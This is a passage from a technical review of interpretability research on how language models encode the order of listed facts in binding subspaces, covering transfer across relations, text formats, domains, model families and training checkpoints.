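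The result doesn't come from a single unusual donor. For each of the 16 donor sets, copying a state for another fact produced the intended answer more often than copying one for the same fact, by at least 68, 50 and 38 percentage points in the three models. But all donors and receivers were lists of people eating foods, so their offsets may already have been similar. The experiment shows that new names and foods don't disrupt the code, but it doesn't show that any offset would work.

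### Six relations

Zhou tested whether ordinal vectors transfer between lists about six relations, such as eating dishes and playing sports. Vectors from the same relation produced the intended answer in 72 percent of cases in Qwen, 47 percent in Gemma and 18 percent in Llama. Vectors from the other relations did so in 70, 46 and 16 percent. Differences in vector length may explain some of this small gap. When Zhou rescaled the vector for eating to the typical length for the receiving relation, its success rate was within five percentage points of that of the relation's own vector in every case.

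The fact addresses for four facts span a three-dimensional subspace in each relation. Zhou compared these subspaces between relations using principal angles. This method finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and then the remaining pair. The cosine for the last pair, which is the worst matched, averages 0.89 in Qwen, 0.78 in Gemma and 0.88 in Llama. For random three-dimensional subspaces, even the best-matched pair has a cosine of about 0.05.

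Zhou describes the six subspaces as nearly coinciding, which fits Qwen and Llama better than Gemma. In Gemma, a cosine of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees, and two of the relations have a cosine of just 0.66. The mismatch seems to have little practical effect, since vectors from other relations work almost as well as a relation's own, even in Gemma.

Facts that relate two people give a similar result. Zhou used lists of facts such as "Alice loves Bob" with five verbs (love, trust, help, visit and pay). A vector averaged over four of the verbs moved the question to another fact almost as reliably as one measured on the fifth, with a difference of at most four points.

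These experiments change the verb and the vocabulary, but all use short sentences with the same structure. They are therefore stronger evidence that the directions are shared across topics than that they are shared across kinds of writing.

### From lists to paragraphs

Zhou therefore also placed the four facts in paragraphs of 37 to 87 words. Each fact is worded differently, such as "For lunch, Petra had the buckwheat", and some mention the food before the person. Two or three unrelated sentences separate the facts.

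When applied unchanged to paragraphs, the original vectors from lists selected the intended fact in 44.5 percent of cases in Qwen, 42.4 percent in Gemma and 14.0 percent in Llama. On lists with the same people and foods, the rates were 80.5, 52.2 and 29.3 percent, respectively. Using the model's own state for the intended question still worked in 83 to 96 percent of cases in the paragraphs, so the facts could still be retrieved.

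If a model used different directions for paragraphs than for lists, vectors measured on paragraphs should work better on paragraphs than vectors measured on lists. To check this, Zhou wrote 16 new sets of facts in both formats and computed vectors from each format.

| Vector measured on | Applied to | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Lists | 78.1% | 52.8% | 22.4% |
| Lists | Paragraphs | 44.0% | 43.4% | 10.2% |
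| Paragraphs | Lists | 41.1% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| Paragraphs | Paragraphs | 40.2% | 32.3% | 8.5% |

The vectors from lists do better than those from paragraphs, even when the receiving text is a paragraph. Zhou concludes that the lower success rate comes from the receiving texts, not from a vector that suits only lists. The vectors from the two formats also point in similar directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.81.

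The same order signal seems to be present in paragraphs, but the shared directions account for less of the query state than they do in lists. The three-dimensional subspace from the lists contains 35 percent of the squared length of the variation between questions about a paragraph in Qwen, 17 percent in Gemma and 34 percent in Llama. The fact's place in the order of mention also explains less of the variation between questions in paragraphs than in lists. In Qwen, it explains 45 percent in paragraphs and 71 percent in lists.

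### Reading the index in another domain

Dai and colleagues examined the subspace's location more directly, using their short stories from five domains: countries, cities, jobs, objects and personal relationships. They took the PLS projection that predicts entity and relation indices in one domain and applied it to the other four.

The predictions were good for some pairs of domains and poor for others, in both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Dai and colleagues conclude that a single projection for all domains is unlikely. They propose that each domain has its own version of the subspace, and that the versions are related by translations (shifts in activation space).

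Projections lose less accuracy when stories change within a domain. The researchers wrote stories about cities and countries in 13 patterns, which differ in how many attributes each person or product has and which relations they share. A projection learned from one pattern generally worked for the others. The main exceptions involved the simplest patterns, where the relation index alone identifies every attribute. Projections also remained accurate when a story left one product and returned to it later.

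A fixed projection can also work with vocabulary it wasn't trained on. In one test, a text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then states that the person living in Canada is female. Using a projection learned from texts with different entities, Dai and colleagues identified the right person from Tulu-2-13b's activation at "female" in 94 percent of texts like this one, where the genders go against the stereotype, and in 95 percent of texts where they match it. Identifying the closer of two people is easier than predicting an index precisely, because a small shift in location may not change which person is closer.

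All these results fit the additive code, in which the average content changes with the subject matter and shifts the labels' location. Training a projection only on cities does not push it to exclude directions that separate cities from jobs, since the cities may hardly differ from one another along those directions.

### Does the translation show a shared geometry?

Predictions in another domain can score poorly even when they preserve the order perfectly. Dai and colleagues measure prediction with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. If the true indices are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the predictions are 3, 4, 5 and 6, R² is −2.2, even though the order and spacing are correct. Subtracting 2 from each prediction raises R² to 1.

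Dai and colleagues tested their proposal by translating the activations from one domain before applying the projection from another. R² improved, which they take as support. But they computed a separate translation for each combination of entity index e and relation index r:

Δ(e, r) = μ₁(e, r) − μ₂(e, r),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for that combination in the projection's own domain and in the new one. After the translation, the average in the new domain is

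μ₂(e, r) + μ₁(e, r) − μ₂(e, r) = μ₁(e, r).

The averages now match regardless of what the new domain looked like before the translation. Choosing an attribute's translation also requires knowing its indices, which the projection is supposed to predict.

A one-dimensional example with four relation indices shows the problem. In the projection's own domain, the average readings are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table gives R² for three possible sets of average readings in the new domain, ignoring any scatter around the averages.

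| Average readings in the new domain | No translation | One translation for all indices | Separate translation for each index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 (same order, different location) | −2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (reversed order) | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 (no order) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Separate translations give a perfect score even if the new domain contains no order information, but success with a single translation requires that the order be the same and only the location differ.

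Dai and colleagues' translation performed better than several alternatives they tested. Some of these were random vectors, or versions of the translation with a random direction or length. These don't move the averages to the right places, so their failure doesn't show whether one common translation would be enough. Another alternative was a matrix trained to convert activations from one domain into those of the other. The matrix has to work from the activation alone, whereas the separate translations depend on the correct indices.

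The most relevant alternative applies the projection to the translation vector alone. If two domains differed only in location, the vector would be the same for every combination of indices, so projecting it couldn't distinguish those combinations. For some pairs of domains, the vector alone predicted the indices better than the untranslated activation did. For others, such as objects to cities or jobs to cities, it did worse.

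Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may contain some information about the indices. This comparison isn't decisive either, because an activation with the right order in the wrong location can score far below zero, and a vector with no index information could score higher by producing a constant reading near the average.

Their theoretical explanation makes a more specific prediction than the one they tested. The explanation treats an activation as the sum of an index component, which all domains share, and a context component, which depends only on the domain. The translation between two domains is then the difference between their context components, so it should be the same for every combination of indices. Averaging the existing translation vectors over all combinations would give this common translation. If it restored the predictions, the domains would differ mainly in location.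 If only the separate translations restored them, the arrangement of the labels would also have to differ.

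## Is the subspace the same across models, and when does it form?

Within one model, an experimenter can add a vector measured in one task to an activation from another task, because both lie in the same space. Different models don't share an activation space. Activations have 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and even when two models have the same number of dimensions, those dimensions needn't correspond.

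"The same subspace in every model" can mean that each model has its own low-dimensional code with similar properties, or that some map, fitted on other data, turns one model's binding vectors into vectors that work in another. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes geometric similarity, which concerns distances and neighbours, from coordinate alignment, which requires the same directions in a common space.

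Two models can have the same distances between labels but need different vectors to move from one label to another. In an invented example, the second label minus the first is (2, 1) in model A, and the third minus the first is (4, 1). In model B, the same differences are (−1, 2) and (−1, 4). The distances match because B's arrangement is A's rotated by 90 degrees. But A's vector (2, 1) is perpendicular to B's (−1, 2), so adding it to an activation in B would not move that activation closer to the second label. A's vector would work in B only after the same rotation.

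The studies of binding in several models all test for a similar organisation. Feng and Steinhardt, Dai and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Zhou, and Li and Webb test each model separately, and Ravulapalli and Chadha compare models using summary statistics. None of them transfers a binding vector from one model to another.

### Replications across families and sizes

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the label edit in Pythia and LLaMA models of several sizes, using the capitals task with three pairs. They moved every label round by one place:

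- first name: Z → Z + Δ_E(2)
- second name: Z → Z − Δ_E(2) + Δ_E(3)
- third name: Z → Z − Δ_E(3)

The first person now has the second label, so the model should give her the second country's capital. The researchers also rotated the labels the other way, did the same with the countries, and scored the answers against the rotated pairing. An edit that only destroyed the labels would score about one third.

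The edit was more effective in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt concluded that these models have more robust structured representations. Part of the increase may come from the task, because an edited model can name the predicted capital only if it can answer such questions at all, which requires recalling the country's capital.

Dai and colleagues (2024) found their order direction in Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code. In all five, moving along it changed the answers much as in Llama2-7B, but they chose the layer and the step size for each model. They give these settings for three of them:

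| Model | Layer | v | α | Length of one step (αv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 10 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Float-7B | 10 | 2.55 | 5.0 | 12.75 |

The finding holds across models, but the measured values differ. A step in Llama2-7B is almost six times as long as one in Llama3-8B.

The fifth object's score rises by about 10 logits at its peak in Float-7B, compared with about 5 in Llama2-7B. Dai and colleagues infer that the code-tuned model is more sensitive to the same step, and suggest that this may help explain why it tracks entities better. However, while the values of v nearly match, α differs, so each step is 1.7 times as long in Float-7B. The edit is also at a different layer. Most of the doubling could come from the larger edit, since the rise per unit of length after four steps is about 0.20 logits in Float-7B and 0.17 in Llama2-7B.

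Zhou tested nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, five of them both before and after instruction tuning, which makes fourteen versions in total. The table shows how often an edit at the last token produced the intended answer in the tuned versions.

| Model | Ordinal vector | Model's own state for the intended question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.0% | 95.7% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0% | 66.1% | 0.73 |
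| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 96.9% | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.4% | 65.2% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.1% | 74.7% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 74.8% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 96.4% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5% | 93.9% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 91.9% | 0.39 |

Steering doesn't improve with model size. In the 3B and 14B Qwen models, even inserting the model's own state often fails, which suggests that editing a single token at a single layer isn't enough in these models. Steering also depends on the prompt format. In the tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the vector's success rate rises from 48.0 percent with the chat format to 72.2 percent with a plain prompt.

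The Qwen2.5 models differ from Gemma and Llama in the ratio in the last column, but Qwen3-8B doesn't group with the Qwen2.5 models. Order of mention explains 71 percent of the variation in Qwen3-8B's query state, more than in Qwen2.5-7B, yet the ordinal vector works less than half as often. How clearly a code appears in the activations therefore poorly predicts how well an averaged vector controls the answer.

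Base models already have the order code, so instruction tuning isn't its source. On identical plain prompts, ordinal vectors succeed in 67.3 percent of cases in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 69.6 percent in the tuned version. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rates are 41.9 percent for the base version and 54.8 percent for the tuned version.

### Binding capacity

If scale strengthens the labels, one might expect larger models to keep more pairs apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha call their midpoint threshold k*. If A(K) is the accuracy with K pairs of an entity and a value, and b is the chance level, k* is the smallest K they tested for which

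A(K) < [A(1) + b] / 2.

They set b at 4 percent, the chance of guessing the right one of 25 possible values. A model with 96 percent accuracy on single pairs reaches its threshold when its accuracy falls below 50 percent.

They excluded one of their 30 models, Pythia-70M, because it could barely recall a single pair. In the Pythia family, k* is 3 at 410 million parameters, 4 at 1.4 billion, 6 at 2.8 billion, and 4 at both 6.9 and 12 billion. In Qwen2.5, it is 3 at 0.5 billion, 10 at 1.5 billion, 24 at 3 billion, and 16 at 7 billion. Four versions of OLMo-2-7B, from the base model to the final instruction-tuned one, all have a k* of 16.

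The thresholds range from 3 to 24. Ravulapalli and Chadha associate this spread with the training recipe, meaning the data, architecture and methods of a model's time. The median is 3 for models with recipes from before 2023 and 16 for later ones, but each group covers the full range. The older OPT-6.7B reaches 24, while the newer OLMoE reaches only 6. The study is observational, so it can't show which part of the recipe causes the difference.

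The bottom of the scale is also hard to interpret, because a model with no binding could still output a random value from the list. It would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so its threshold would be 2 or 3. The older models' median of 3 is hardly better than random guessing.

The finer measurement, made on models of up to 3 billion parameters, is K₅₀, the number of pairs at which a curve fitted to accuracy falls halfway to chance. K₅₀ grows roughly as the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by about 1.8. After adjusting for size, Ravulapalli and Chadha find no detectable effect of recipe, but only three of the eleven models in this fit are recent. Pythia's k* also doubles between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and levels off only beyond the range of the finer measurement, so the flat Pythia result doesn't clearly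 contradict the trend. But the two measurements can differ sharply for a single model, such as OPT-1.3B, which has a k* of 10 and a K₅₀ of 38.

These results do not refute the 2023 claim about scale. Feng and Steinhardt tested whether changing a label changes the answer as predicted, always with three pairs, whereas k* measures how many pairs a model can handle. A model could rely on its labels with three pairs but run out of distinguishable labels at five. Another could handle many pairs by matching names and make little use of order labels. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the two properties may vary separately and call for an experiment that measures both.

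Accuracy also can't show where retrieval fails. If a model is right 52 percent of the time and its guesses are right 4 percent of the time, it may have kept every value but found the right one in only half of the cases, or it may have lost half of the values and found all the others.

### Comparing the geometry of different models

Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for an explanation of capacity in the activations at the entity tokens. They computed an effective dimension for these vectors, the participation ratio

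(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and n if it is spread equally over n. Across 29 models, it correlates with k* at 0.64. Models from the same family aren't independent, however. When the comparison allows for this, the difference in effective dimension between older and newer recipes is no longer distinguishable from zero.

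A bigger problem for studying the binding subspace is that the paper recommends subtracting the average vector for each place in the list. It does so because an entity's place accounts for at least 98 percent of the variance in the raw vectors in seven of the eight models it examines more closely. Under the additive code, each average is the average content plus the binding vector for that place, so the subtraction removes the binding vector too. The remainder describes how a model represents the entities' identities and, as expected, a probe can identify the entity from it every time.

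The results also depend heavily on processing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effective dimension is 1.3 when a few coordinates with huge values dominate and 35.3 after every coordinate is rescaled. The script behind the published comparison no longer exists, and its numbers are hard to match to a processing method. The published median overlap between entity vectors is 0.39 for older recipes and 0.18 for newer ones, but the overlap in the eight models is 0.84 to 1.00 with the place averages left in and below 0.01 with them removed. Ravulapalli and Chadha disclose most of these problems and draw no conclusion about mechanism.

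### When the order code forms during training

Zhou repeated the query-state tests on ten publicly released training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The table shows seven. "New names" compares the ordinal vector with the change in texts about other people. "Reversed facts" compares the changes for the same two people when the facts appear in opposite orders.

| Training tokens | Correct answers | Cosine, new names | Cosine, reversed facts | Variation explained by order (best layer) |
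|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.3% | 0.09 | +0.98 | 0% |
| 17 billion | 24.9% | 0.37 | +0.25 | 29% |
| 42 billion | 50.0% | 0.70 | −0.61 | 52% |
| 210 billion | 67.4% | 0.79 | −0.74 | 74% |
| 839 billion | 86.1% | 0.75 | −0.56 | 62% |
| 3.9 trillion | 89.2% | 0.77 | −0.59 | 66% |
| Released model | 92.4% | 0.85 | −0.78 | 71% |

At 5 billion tokens, the change is nearly the same whichever fact comes first, as if the model represented questions by the person they name. By 42 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the way to the 3.9-trillion-token checkpoint, swapping the order of the facts reverses the change, although the model still answers only half of the questions correctly.

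The early stage may not reflect much of a strategy. A model that ignored the facts and encoded only the words of the question would also produce a cosine near +1, and the 5-billion-token model's accuracy of 1.3 percent suggests that it makes little use of the list. Even in fully trained models, the query state is first organised by the person named, and by order only in later layers. The 5-billion-token model may lack that second step.

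Order is readable before the model can use it. At 17 billion tokens, the model does no better than guessing among the four answers, yet order already explains 29 percent of the variation at the best layer. At the layer Zhou used to compare checkpoints, ordinal vectors succeed 16.3 percent of the time at that stage, about the same as random vectors at 16.0 percent. At 42 billion tokens, ordinal vectors succeed 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for random ones. Their success peaks at 210 billion tokens and then declines, partly because the layers that hold the address shift during training. These results come from one training run, so the token counts may not apply to other models.

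Longer lists take longer to learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained small transformers directly on their recall task, using two independent implementations. In the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the median number of training steps needed by about 6 in one implementation and 4 in the other.

### Data diversity

Researchers can't tell from a released language model which features of its training data led to the labels. Li and Webb therefore varied the training data for the small networks that learned their five-token binding task, and measured how often the label edit switched the answer.

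In one experiment, they made some of the vocabulary role-exclusive in training, so that half of these tokens appeared only as entities and the other half only as attributes. They then swapped the two sets at test time. The label edit switched the answer in 100 percent of cases when no tokens were role-exclusive and in 44 percent when all of them were. In another experiment, they varied the vocabulary size. The edit switched the answer in 23 percent of cases with five tokens and in close to 100 percent with every larger vocabulary. Five tokens allow at most a few hundred possible prompts, few enough for a network to memorise.

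The 44 percent figure doesn't separate two possible failures. The networks may not have formed general labels, or they may have formed them but been unable to attach them to tokens in unfamiliar roles. Since each item always occupies the same token position, the task also can't show whether the labels encode order.

In Li and Webb's other task, the abstract code can form long after the network learns to do the task. The network is given three tokens, the third of which repeats either the first or the second, and has to complete a new example in the same way. When a 12-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50 tokens reached 95 percent accuracy, the corresponding edit never switched its answer. The edit began to work only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. In OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, the order code appeared before the model answered reliably. Li and Webb attribute the delay to a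 shortcut based on simple token statistics, which a small vocabulary makes possible but the varied text in OLMo's training data would not.

A much smaller, two-layer transformer learned the same task more slowly but had no such delay. By the time it was accurate, the edit worked in 96 percent of cases. Larger size therefore doesn't always make a structured code more likely, and it can make a shortcut easier to learn when the data has too little variety.

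### Do large models converge on one representation?

Because large models in two unrelated families had learned the same strategy, Feng and Steinhardt conjectured in their 2023 paper that models might converge on one "ultimate representation" as they get larger. If so, findings about one large model would hold for others.

This has held up fairly well as a claim about organisation. Researchers have since found order codes in Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the same three retrieval mechanisms in nine models. But the evidence that scale drives the agreement is weak. Zhou finds the code at 1.5 billion parameters and no stronger steering at 32 billion. Li and Webb get labels from a 35-million-parameter network without attention, which suggests that the demands of the task may be enough to produce them. Models that respond the same way to an edit may also use different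 mechanisms. On the repetition task, Li and Webb's transformers lack two kinds of attention head that earlier work had found in large language models.

Research on convergence in general also favours a weaker claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for chance agreement and finds that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry, so some similarity doesn't come from learning. Both studies compare how models represent whole inputs, not binding labels.

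Testing the stronger claim, that one model's binding subspace maps onto another's, requires a map that wasn't fitted on the binding vectors. The addresses of four facts give three independent difference vectors, and there is always a linear map from three independent vectors to any other three. A map fitted on the binding vectors would therefore succeed even if the two models' codes had nothing in common.

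*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows how to avoid this. It uses news text to fit a rotation between separately trained models of different languages, then uses the same rotation to carry the activation of a word, such as a country's name, from one model to the other. The second model's answers change accordingly, so the rotation transfers factual content it wasn't fitted on. Binding may be harder to transfer. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) rotates five models into a common space and matches texts across them with 91 to 93 percent accuracy at the final layer, but not in the middle layers, where most studies find the order code.

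For binding, one could fit a map from Qwen to Llama on ordinary prose, use it to convert Qwen's vector from the first fact to the second, and add the result, suitably scaled, to Llama's query state. The two models would share more than a way of organising facts if Llama then answered with the second fact about as often as it does with its own vector, and with the third fact when given Qwen's converted vector for the third.
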